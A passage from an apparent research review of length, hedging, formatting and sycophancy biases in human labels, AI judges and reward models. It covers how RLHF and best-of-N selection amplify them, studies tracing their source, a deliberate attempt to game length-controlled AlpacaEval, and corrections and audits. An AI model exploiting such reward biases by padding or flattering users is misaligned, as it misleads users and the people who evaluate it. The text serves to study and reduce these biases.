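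| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |

For length, the models picked the longer version much less often, but their agreement with people barely rose. If every changed choice went from the longer version to the shorter, the models switched to the majority's choice on about 9% of pairs and away from it on about 6%. The models had learned to mark down length in general without learning when people minded it. Noise in the human votes may also have hidden some of the improvement.

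These results show that new labels can change a reward model's bias, but not where the bias came from. Training a model to reject padding should weaken its preference for padding whether that preference came from people, ArmoRM or pretraining. To test where the bias came from, one could train two new reward models from the same starting point, one on the original labels and one on labels without the suspected bias.

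### How a weak cue grows

A small preference in the labels can become a large one in a trained model, both when the reward model learns from the labels and when further training uses the reward model's scores.

At the first stage, a reward model may learn a verbosity bias from human labels even if the raters have none, because it may use length as a stand-in for something it can't detect. Suppose raters care only about useful facts, and the longer answer has more of them in 70 of 100 pairs. A reward model that can measure length but can't distinguish facts from filler learns to score the longer answer ln(70/30), or about 0.85 points, higher. If raters then compare a padded answer with a plain one containing the same facts, they split evenly, but the model predicts that 70% of them will choose the padded one.

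At the second stage, the training algorithm looks for answers that the reward model scores highly. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the mathematics for any feature of an answer. They assume that training reaches the best possible trade-off between a high score and the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If padded answers always score higher than plain ones by the same gap, their result reduces to

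odds of padding after training = odds before × e^(gap / penalty weight)

This is the formula behind the earlier example, in which a gap of 0.4 and a penalty weight of 0.1 led a model that initially padded half its answers to pad about 98% of them. A model that initially padded one answer in 1,000 would end up padding only about 5%. The growth in padding therefore depends on how often the starting model pads its answers, as well as on the labels.

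Shapira and colleagues also analyse best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. If the answers are otherwise equally good, a padded answer is picked whenever at least one is available, whether the gap is 0.4 or 0.001. If a model pads 20% of its answers, the highest-scoring of eight will therefore be padded 1 − 0.8⁸ = 83% of the time. Differences in quality between real answers weaken this effect, but a preference too small to notice in the labels can still determine which answer is picked when two are close in quality.

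A test that reports only average scores can even be wrong about whether training will make padding more common. Suppose plain answers score 0, nine padded answers in ten score −0.5, and the tenth scores 3. Padded answers then average −0.15, which is worse than plain ones. Training with a penalty weight of 10 makes padding slightly rarer, but a weight of 1 multiplies the odds of padding by about 2.6, because strong optimisation concentrates on the few answers with very high scores.

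The paper's experiments concern sycophancy. For questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30% to 40% of these questions, the reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score. Best-of-N selection made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

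They see their analysis as support for replacing human feedback with rules or AI oversight, which would avoid inheriting human biases. But the formula applies no matter who supplied the labels, so if an AI judge prefers padding, training will amplify that preference in the same way.

### Length in early RLHF experiments

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tracked length from the labels to the reward model to the trained model. People compared answers in only one of their three datasets, WebGPT, which contains long answers to general questions. The Stack labels come from upvotes on technical answers. RLCD uses no raters, and instead prompts a model for a helpful reply and an unhelpful one, then labels the helpful one as preferred.

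| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer is preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward score and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| The same correlation after balancing the labels | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |
| Reward model's accuracy, before and after balancing | 61.5%, 52.6% | 70%, 61.9% | 80%, 73.1% |
| Average answer length in tokens, before and after RLHF | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |

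The 55.7% preference for length in the labels and the reward model's correlation of 0.72 with length are on different scales, so comparing them doesn't show how much the model amplified the bias. A reward model that had learned only a tiny bonus for length would have a correlation of 1, even if it predicted exactly the 55.7% preference found in the labels. A high correlation can therefore mean that the model learned little besides length. That fits WebGPT, which has the weakest preference for length in its labels, the highest correlation and the least accurate reward model.

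Singhal and colleagues found further signs of this. During training, the reward models had low confidence on most pairs, and the few pairs on which they had high confidence tended to be those in which the longer answer was preferred. In most of their high-confidence mistakes, they scored the longer answer higher when the shorter one was preferred.

Answer length grows more clearly during the optimisation stage. On WebGPT, answers more than doubled in length during RLHF. To find out how much of the rise in reward came from length, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers into bands of 20 tokens and compared scores within each band before and after training. The rise within bands was only 2% of the total on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, and the rest came from longer answers.

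They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a longer target length. AI evaluators preferred the resulting model to the starting model 56% of the time on WebGPT, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. The results on the other datasets were just as close. The evaluators may have favoured length, but length alone can't explain their choices, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model produced even longer text on WebGPT and won only 48% of the time.

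Balancing the labels by length comes closest to testing whether the bias came from them, which the counterfactual retraining did not test. For each difference in length, such as 20 tokens, Singhal and colleagues discarded excess pairs so that the longer answer was preferred as often as the shorter one. They then trained new reward models on the remaining pairs.

The correlation with length disappeared on WebGPT and Stack. The WebGPT result is hard to interpret because the new reward model was barely more accurate than chance and may have learned almost nothing. The Stack model kept much of its accuracy, which is good evidence that its preference for length came from the labels. But those labels were upvotes, and voters may have had good reason to prefer fuller technical answers, so the experiment doesn't show that they had a verbosity bias.

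On RLCD, the correlation barely changed. The balanced data no longer favoured length overall, so the reward model may have learned another feature that correlates with length, such as detail, or the preference may have come partly from the base model. No rater chose between the RLCD answers, so a reward model can come to favour length even when no person preferred the longer answers.

### How few biased pairs it takes

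In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) added a bias to the labels instead of removing one. They deleted every example with bold text or lists from a preference dataset, then added a small number of pairs containing the same answer with and without that formatting, with the formatted version labeled as preferred. The table shows how often reward models trained on this data chose the formatted version in 200 test pairs.

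| Biased pairs added, as a share of the data | Bold text | Lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The dataset had at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.14% is at most about 100 pairs. They had such a large effect partly because the two answers in each pair differed only in format, so nothing else could explain which one was chosen. Zhang and colleagues had also removed all other examples of the format, so no other pairs contradicted these.

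Length would probably be harder to shift this way. Every answer has a length, so tens of thousands of other pairs would dilute the effect of 100 biased ones. Epistemic markers are closer to bold text because they are rare, appearing in only about 3% to 5% of the texts that Zhou and colleagues searched. A few dozen pairs in which a rater rejected "I'm not sure" might teach a reward model to penalise hedges, even if the dataset as a whole shows almost no preference. Nobody has run this experiment with markers.

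Training a language model with the biased reward models increased its use of bold text and lists. The increase was larger when the reward model kept scoring new answers during training than when it scored one batch at the start. With repeated scoring, 20,000 prompts produced about as much bias as 60,000 did with a single batch. A model that receives scores for its latest answers can keep moving towards whatever the reward model scores highly.

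Zhang and colleagues also compared existing models with their training data. In one mixture of 700,000 answer pairs, the preferred answers contained more bold text, lists, links and affirmative phrases than the rejected ones, but fewer emojis and exclamation marks. A reward model trained on this mixture gave higher scores to answers with the first four features and lower scores to answers with the other two. A match on all six features is better evidence that the model learned its biases from the labels than a single correlation would be.

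Not every model's bias matched its training labels. Zephyr, which was trained on GPT-4's preferences, chose answers with exclamation marks 72% of the time, but the paper's counts show that exclamation marks were slightly less common in the preferred answers in the training data (22.5%) than in the rejected ones (24.0%). The paper nevertheless calls Zephyr's choices consistent with that data.

### The same labels on different base models

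Even without any biased pairs, the reward model chose bold text 57.5% of the time. With 200 test pairs, this might be chance, or the base model may already have had this preference.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested for such preferences by training reward models from two base models, Llama and Gemma, with identical labels and settings. They had each one score every token in its vocabulary as a reply to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama models gave relatively high scores to words about achievement and independence, such as "freedom", and the Gemma models gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love". The base models differed in the same way before any preference training.

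The gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed early in training on the Skywork labels, then stayed about the same. With another dataset, closing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs, and models built on a third base, Qwen, still differed from both.

The study covers only values and one-word replies, so it doesn't show that pretraining creates a preference for length. But it used the same labels as Bharadwaj and colleagues' reward models, and it shows that 77,000 of them were too few to erase the preferences inherited from the base model. Repeating the experiment with padded answers would be straightforward.

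Two of those four reward models, from a series called GRM, may have another source of bias. Christian and colleagues describe the GRM models they tested as trained on 632,000 other preference pairs as well as the Skywork data. A preference for length could have come from those pairs, so checking the Skywork labels alone can't rule out that it came from human choices.

### Why prompted judges are harder to trace

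Bharadwaj and colleagues also prompted three commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to judge the same pairs. Their developers don't publish the preference data used in training, so outside researchers can't check whether the labels favoured length, and can't retrain the models on different labels. For the same reason, Saito and colleagues' suggestion that GPT-4 learned its preference from human data remains a guess.

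The argument also has a gap, because a chatbot that has learned to write long answers won't necessarily prefer them when it judges. RLHF usually trains a chatbot to write answers, whereas a reward model learns to reproduce preference labels and so can learn their biases directly. The chatbot might still prefer long answers if judges favour text that resembles their own, a tendency that Zhang and colleagues mention. Human labels would then affect its verdicts only through its writing style.

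The sycophancy results are a reason to consider prompted judges and reward models separately. The prompted judges picked the more flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people, while the reward models picked it slightly less often than people did.

The prompt is the only source of bias that outsiders can test on a commercial model. In *Judging the Judges*, for example, a more detailed prompt made GPT-4o favour padded answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues' prompt asked only which answer was better, so explicit criteria such as detail or completeness can't explain the judges' preferences in their experiment.

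GPT-4's labels also favour length more in some datasets than in others. In figures that Zhang and colleagues compiled, the answers GPT-4 preferred in AlpacaEval were 36% longer on average than the ones it rejected. In UltraFeedback, where it scored answers on separate criteria such as truthfulness, they were only 13% longer. The answers that people preferred in Chatbot Arena were 20% longer. The datasets contain different answers, so GPT-4's scoring instructions may not explain the difference, but the figures show that its labels don't always favour length more than people's do.

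Some developers of open models release a version from each stage of training. Zhou and colleagues compared such versions to see how RLHF changed the way models express confidence, and the same versions could be tested as judges of padded or hedged answers. But a model without instruction training may not understand the judging task, and if it chose answers at random, it would look unbiased.

A better experiment would start from a model that can already judge. Researchers would train one copy on ordinary human labels and another on labels balanced for length, then use the same prompt to have both judge the same pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair padded. If only the first copy came to favour padding, that would show that human labels can bias a prompted judge's verdicts. Only a commercial judge's developers could repeat the test on it.

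## Reducing the biases in labels, judges and reward models

Developers can reduce a bias without knowing where it came from. They can change how people label answers, adjust an AI judge's verdicts, or remove part of a reward model's score. The evidence is weakest for human labelling, because researchers have rarely compared the same task with and without a safeguard.

### Changing the labelling task

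Asking raters about accuracy separately is one safeguard against overall verdicts in which length or tone can substitute for accuracy. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had raters judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. This significantly improved GPT-4's judgements, especially of accuracy, but not those of crowdworkers. Earlier results also cast doubt on the safeguard. Padding raised the scores that Goldberg and colleagues' evaluators gave on all four of their criteria, and Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers marked few errors in assertive answers even when finding errors was their only task.

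A detailed checklist separates the criteria further. When the lawyers in the study by Yang and colleagues used one, their scores favoured the version meant to be better in 54.2% of comparisons, against 66.9% when they chose directly between two texts. But that version was almost always the longer one, and in the length-reversal experiment, length accounted for about 13 points of the lawyers' success. Without the effect of length, lawyers choosing directly would have picked the better version around 55% of the time, about as often as with the checklist. The checklist may therefore have removed a length bias, or it may just be a noisier method.

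Giving judges reference answers looks more promising. The nine people who judged EMBER's answers had the right answer beside each one, and hedges barely affected their accuracy. However, no comparison group worked without the references, so it isn't clear how much they helped.

There is also no direct test of giving raters more time. Wu and Aji made crowdworkers wait 20 seconds before submitting a verdict, but every worker had the same delay, so its effect is unknown. The delay was also short, as most people need more than half a minute to read a 100-word answer and a 50-word one. These crowdworkers gave long answers with several major errors a higher Elo rating (1025) than short correct answers (970). At those ratings, the flawed answer would win about 58% of direct comparisons, counting ties as half a win.

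Better-qualified raters judged the same answers more accurately. Comparisons by Wu and Aji's 20 experts, who all had at least a master's degree, gave the flawed answers a rating of 892 and the short correct ones 1029, so the flawed answer would win about 31% of the time. These ratings are rough because the experts judged just 200 comparisons across 12 kinds of answer. Practising lawyers and experienced reviewers still favoured longer texts. Expertise is also different from training against a bias, and nobody appears to have measured the same raters' length or confidence bias before and after such training.

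Ordinary quality checks don't solve this problem. *Play Favorites* (2025) describes a trained in-house team whose managers removed anyone who repeatedly failed attention checks and had others redo their work. On 210 answers that a more expert team had also labelled, the annotators matched the experts 91% of the time on average. These checks can catch carelessness and misunderstanding, but if both teams preferred long answers, a label biased towards length would count as correct.

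### Hidden test pairs

Developers could instead take pairs of responses that differ only in length or tone and hide them in a rater's ordinary work. This would measure the rater's bias, but there seems to be no published evidence that it reduces bias in preference labels.

One way to measure the effect of padding is to pair a plain answer and its padded copy with the same rival answer, and show the two pairs to different raters. Raters who saw the plain and padded versions side by side would realize what was being tested. If the plain version beats the rival in 50 of 100 comparisons and the padded version in 60, padding raised the win rate by 10 percentage points. The same design can measure the effect of adding "I'm certain" to an answer.

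Twenty such choices are enough to detect only a strong bias in one person. A rater with no preference has about a 2% chance of picking the padded version at least 15 times, and a rater who favours it 60% of the time has only about a 13% chance. Developers can detect weaker biases only by combining many raters' choices.

The hidden pairs should also include a few with an obviously better answer, because a rater who doesn't read the responses can look unbiased. In a small human test of formatting, *Judging the Judges* found that one volunteer chose "Response 1" for all 30 pairs. The order was random, so this person appeared to choose formatted text 14 times and plain text 16 times. The study excluded these answers.

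### Rubrics and instructions for AI judges

Prompts are easier to test, because the same judge can compare the same answers under each one. *Judging the Judges* tested the scoring rubric from its detailed prompt without the rest of that prompt. The five judges' agreement with human labels on MT-Bench changed by −1.0 to +2.2 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

Asking for step-by-step analysis didn't reduce any judge's preference for padding. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score stayed at +0.40, and the other four judges' scores rose, including GPT-4o's from −0.04 to +0.26. Combining the analysis with the rubric and running each pair in both orders reduced the preference only in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

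As with Claude Sonnet 4, the combined method made Gemini 2.5 Flash agree more with people but also favour padding more. Flash's agreement with human labels rose from 63.5% to 71.0%, the highest in the study, so a developer who chose the prompt with the best agreement would have made the bias towards padding worse.

Step-by-step analysis did help with some other kinds of superficial appeal. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 74.0% to 87.0% on LLMBar, a benchmark in which the worse answer has attractive but misleading features.

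Telling a judge to ignore a feature is unreliable too. In Lukassen and colleagues' study, judges reacted to padding even when told to ignore length, and Llama-3-70B still marked down hedged answers after a warning about epistemic markers. A developer can't know whether such an instruction works without testing it on padded and hedged answers.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Another option is to correct the judge's results statistically without changing the judge. AlpacaEval originally reported the share of its instructions on which GPT-4 Turbo preferred a model's answer to a baseline model's. Its designers didn't control for length at first because people had shown similar biases in their data. Once the benchmark had a public leaderboard, models could score much higher by writing longer answers.

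Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimate what the win rate would be if the two answers were equally long. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

P(m beats b) = σ(θ_m − θ_b + φ · tanh(d / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b)γ_x)

Here m is the model under test and b is the baseline. The θ terms are their overall strengths, d is the difference in length between their answers, and s is the standard deviation of such differences. The weight φ measures how much length matters for that model. The last term accounts for some instructions x being harder than others. Because tanh levels off, an extra hundred words matter less when the gap is already large.

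To get the length-controlled win rate, they set the length term to zero and average over the instructions:

LC win rate = 100 × average of σ(θ_m − θ_b + (ψ_m − ψ_b)γ_x)

Suppose a model is weaker than the baseline (θ_m − θ_b = −0.4), φ is 1 and the instruction term is 0. If the model's answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is tanh(1) = 0.76, and the model wins σ(0.36), or 59% of the time. If they are one standard deviation shorter, it wins σ(−1.16), or 24%. The length-controlled win rate is σ(−0.4), or 40%, in both cases.

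Dubois and colleagues tested how well this works on real models by prompting several to be as concise or as detailed as possible.

| Model | Win rate: concise | Standard | Detailed | Length-controlled: concise | Standard | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 23% | 50% | 64% | 42% | 50% | 52% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 14% | 18% | 25% | 23% | 24% | 23% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9% | 16% | 24% | 18% | 25% | 30% |

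The correction removed nearly all of the benefit that GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral got from a prompt asking for more detail, but Claude 2.1 still gained five points. Some of that gain may be fair, since asking for detail can also produce more useful information.

Length can still affect the corrected score in other ways. When *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) varied the length limit given to one Llama 3 8B model, the model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29%.

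Dubois and colleagues also tried to game their own method. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for good answers that were about as long as the baseline's. The regression attributed the poor results to shortness, which raised the win rate from 3.7% before correction to 25.9%. A mild penalty on large values of φ reduced it to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected rate.

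### Checking a correction against human rankings

Across 38 models, the correction raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. An increase that large could arise by chance (p = 0.07), but a bigger problem is that Chatbot Arena's voters may favour long answers too. In the style-control regression, length had more weight in their votes than any other style feature.

If the voters are biased, a judge can agree with them more without becoming unbiased or ranking answers correctly. Suppose voters give longer answers an undeserved bonus of 0.25 and the judge gives them 0.60, which is 0.35 more. Removing the judge's bonus completely would leave it 0.25 below the voters' bonus. That gap is smaller, so the judge's correlation with the voters would probably rise. The judge would match the voters best if the correction left a bonus of 0.25.

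The higher correlation is therefore some evidence that AlpacaEval's judge favoured length more than the voters did, but it doesn't show that the corrected ranking is free of bias. Dubois and colleagues call Chatbot Arena a "silver standard" and acknowledge that its voters may focus on surface features. Comparing against the style-controlled ranking would help somewhat, but that ranking can also remove credit for useful detail. Questions with verified answers would give a more independent check.

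The same concern applies to the regression. If a model writes longer answers where detail helps most, φ includes some of the value of that detail. Matching answers by length, as Hu and colleagues did with AdapAlpaca, has the same drawback. Length-controlled AlpacaEval also corrects a model's average win rate, not the verdict on each pair, so it can't correct an AI judge's preference labels for training.

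### Removing a direction inside a reward model

A reward model scores each answer separately, so a correction to the model can change each score. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested such a correction on five reward models: three recent models from the Skywork series, a recent one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and an older OpenAssistant model based on DeBERTa.

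Before a reward model produces its score, it represents the answer as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Fein and colleagues collected these states for verbose and concise versions of correct answers to the same questions. They averaged each group and subtracted one average from the other, which gave a direction, p, that separates verbose answers from concise ones. They scaled p to length 1 and removed it from the hidden state, h, of any new answer:

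corrected h = h − α(p · h)p

The product p · h measures how far the state lies along the verbose direction, and α sets how much of that component to remove, with α = 1 removing all of it. The model then calculates its score from what is left, so it doesn't need retraining.

Suppose, for example, that a state has only two numbers and the score is half the first number plus the second. A verbose answer with the state (3, 4) scores 5.5, and a concise answer with the same content and the state (1, 4) scores 4.5. If the verbose direction is (1, 0), the correction changes both states to (0, 4), and both answers score 4.

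This works only if the model stores a feature mostly along one direction. That was nearly true of length in the AllenAI model. A simple classifier could separate verbose from concise answers almost perfectly (0.996, where 0.5 is chance), but scored only 0.509 once a single direction was removed. For the smallest Skywork model, it still scored 0.770 after the removal, so some information about length remained. The method failed for sycophancy, because reducing agreement with users who were wrong also reduced agreement with users who were right.

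### Results for length

For the length test, Fein and colleagues had a small Llama model answer school maths problems many times and picked a correct and an incorrect solution of similar length, averaging 171 and 184 words. They then had the model expand the correct solution to an average of 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

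| Reward model | Concise correct: before | After | Verbose correct: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa couldn't distinguish correct from incorrect solutions when they were about equally long. Its score of 83.7% on verbose solutions therefore came from their length or something correlated with it, and the correction lowered that score to about chance.

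The four newer models had the opposite problem and were 7 to 25 points less accurate when the correct solution was verbose. Their developers had curated the training data to discourage a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can make a model prefer a short wrong answer to a long right one. The correction recovered most of the lost accuracy in three of the models, but the two-point gain for Skywork-Llama-8B could be due to chance.

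The longer versions may also have scored lower because the small model that wrote them introduced mistakes or clumsy explanations, which a reward model should mark down. The direction comes from the same kind of rewrite, so removing it could also hide these flaws. The double-rewrite method of Reber and colleagues would help separate the effect of these flaws from the effect of length.

The correction had little effect on general accuracy. On RewardBench 2, a broad test of reward models, average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The largest drops, of about two points, were in DeBERTa and the AllenAI model.

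Fein and colleagues also used the reward models to choose the best of 64 answers to the same prompt, after building a new direction from general requests. Within each set of 64, the average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04. An earlier method, which estimates how scores change with length across all prompts together, reduced the correlation in the combined data from 0.32 to 0.04 but left the average strength within each set at about 0.12. A correction that works on average can therefore still favour length within individual prompts.

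### Results for hedged answers

To test how reward models treat uncertainty, Fein and colleagues used questions from four benchmarks and compared plain answers with versions that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". They argue that a reward model should rank a plain right answer highest, then a hedged right answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and a plain wrong answer last.

Overall, every model tested preferred plain wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. The only exception on any single benchmark was the AllenAI model, which preferred the hedged wrong answer 62.6% of the time on PlausibleQA. The first two columns of results below are simple averages of the four benchmarks. The last two show how much accuracy the models lost when the right answer was hedged and the wrong one was not.

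| Reward model | Prefers hedged wrong to plain wrong: before | After | Accuracy lost when the right answer is hedged: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 34% | 46% | 9.4 points | −3.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 5% | 60% | 30.6 points | −1.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 13% | 64% | 23.1 points | 1.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 26% | 70% | 22.6 points | 0.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 5% | 60% | 27.1 points | 0.8 |

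Removing the direction for hedging almost eliminated the loss of accuracy. It also made the models prefer a hedged wrong answer much more often, though still far from always.

The hedge adds seven words, so length might explain some of the original penalty in models that mark down verbosity. It can't explain the result for DeBERTa, which strongly favoured longer maths solutions but still penalised hedges. No people judged these answers, so the experiment measures errors in the reward models and doesn't compare them with human raters.

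### When a correction goes too far

A correction can also make a reward model favour unnecessary hedges. When a model can already identify the right answer, it should prefer the plain version to the hedged one. Before the correction, the four newer models did so about 95% to 99% of the time. Afterwards, all five models preferred the hedged version on roughly 28% to 41% of these questions. They favoured plain answers more often when they could identify the right answer than when they couldn't, so accuracy still affected their preferences. But training with such a model could encourage a system to put "I'm not sure" in front of answers it has good reason to trust.

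The strength of the correction also matters. Fein and colleagues labelled answers with low, medium or high confidence and measured the correlation between a reward model's preference for higher confidence and its ability to identify the right answer. Removing the confidence directions completely raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Half that strength left the Llama model's correlation unchanged, and one and a half times that strength brought the correlation close to zero for both models.

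Length corrections carry the same risk. On the varied answers in RewardBench 2, the AllenAI model's scores already rose with length, and removing the direction built from maths problems raised the correlation between score and length from 0.37 to 0.44. This may be harmless if the longer answers there were better, but removing a direction to correct a bias against verbose maths answers could create a bias towards length on other tasks.

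Retraining on altered labels can overcorrect too. Bharadwaj and colleagues' counterfactual data augmentation made reward models choose longer answers much less often but barely improved their agreement with people. Leng and colleagues' reward adjustment improved calibration, but on one test the trained model's confidence no longer separated right answers from wrong ones.

Treating the whole preference for longer answers as bias can cause overcorrection. *BA-DPO* (2026), which adjusts DPO training for a chosen bias, measured this preference in MultiPref. Among pairs with clearly unequal lengths, the longer answer won 73% of the time, or 0.99 in log-odds. Subtracting all 0.99 would also penalise every longer answer that won because it was more useful. A smaller adjustment would be safer, but the labels alone aren't enough to determine its size.

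*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* avoids this guess by adding the desired length to the request. When the longer answer in a training pair had won, the method made two copies of the pair. One copy had a limit that both answers met, so the longer answer still won. The other had a limit that only the shorter answer met, so the shorter answer won instead. Llama 2 70B exceeded the limit in 65.8% of test answers after ordinary DPO training, but in 7.1% after training with these extra pairs. When no limit was stated, its answers averaged 220 words, compared with 211 after ordinary DPO, so the method helps users who ask for brevity but doesn't remove padding otherwise.

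### Checking finished models for excess length

Even if a reward model passes these tests, developers need to check the language model trained with it. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* introduces YapBench, a set of 304 prompts that need only a very short reply. Sixty are empty or unclear messages that call for a brief question or acknowledgement, 126 are simple factual questions, and 118 are requests for one line of code.

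Each prompt comes with the shortest reply that its creators considered correct, clear and sufficient. The score for one reply is

YapScore = max(0, length of reply − length of shortest sufficient reply)

in characters. For "Who wrote 1984?", the shortest reply is "George Orwell", with 13 characters. "George Orwell wrote 1984." has 25, so its YapScore is 12. The overall YapIndex is the average of the median scores for the three types of prompt.

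The study tested 76 models around the end of 2025. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, had the lowest YapIndex, at 23 characters, while GPT-5.2 scored 87. GPT-5.2 wrote a median of 190 extra characters in reply to unclear messages but only 21 around one-line code. Among the 57 models with known release dates, newer ones tended to be slightly wordier, but the correlation was weak (0.21).

YapBench doesn't check whether a reply is right, and an empty reply would get the best possible score, zero. It also can't show whether preference training caused the extra text. A developer could learn more by testing the same model before and after preference training, and by adding prompts that need a detailed answer. If answers to those prompts become incomplete as the YapIndex falls, the correction for verbosity has gone too far. To check for excess confidence, the developer would need a separate test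 of how often the model is right when it hedges and when it doesn't.

### Auditing a judge against people

An audit should compare people and the judge on the same pairs and include some questions with verified answers, since the two may share a bias. A practical procedure has six steps:

1. Choose prompts like those the judge will see in use. For those with verified answers, make the right answer the longer or more confident one in exactly half of the pairs.
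2. Write a padded version and a hedged version of each plain answer. Add a version with useful detail, and one with neutral words that match the length of the hedge. Have someone check that the padding adds no facts and the hedge doesn't withdraw the answer.
3. Give people and the judge the same instructions, including the same option to declare a tie. Randomise the order for people, run the judge in both orders, and use many raters so that one person's taste doesn't decide the result.
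4. Calculate how often people and the judge choose each version, counting ties as half. Use individual human votes, not majorities, and rerun some pairs to see how often the judge changes its verdict by chance.
5. Check that the judge still prefers a complete answer to a shortened one and a hedged right answer to a plain wrong one.
6. After any correction, repeat the audit on new pairs.

Length and confidence each need enough pairs of their own. For a 95% margin of error m on one rater group's preference rate p, the number of pairs is

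n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

This is largest when p is 0.5. For the difference between people and the judge, the formula uses the share of pairs on which a person and the judge choose differently instead of p(1 − p). The last column is based on an assumed share of 40%, close to the rate at which Bharadwaj and colleagues' reward models differed from the human majority.

| Margin of error | Pairs for one preference rate | Pairs for the difference between people and the judge |
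|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 97 | 154 |
| ±5 points | 385 | 615 |
| ±3 points | 1,068 | 1,708 |

Suppose that in 615 pairs people choose the padded version 55% of the time and the judge chooses it 63% of the time. The difference is 8 points, give or take 5, so the judge very probably favours padding more than people do. The margin on each rate is about 4 points, so people favour it too. Adjusting the judge to match people would leave it with a preference of about 5 points for text that adds nothing.
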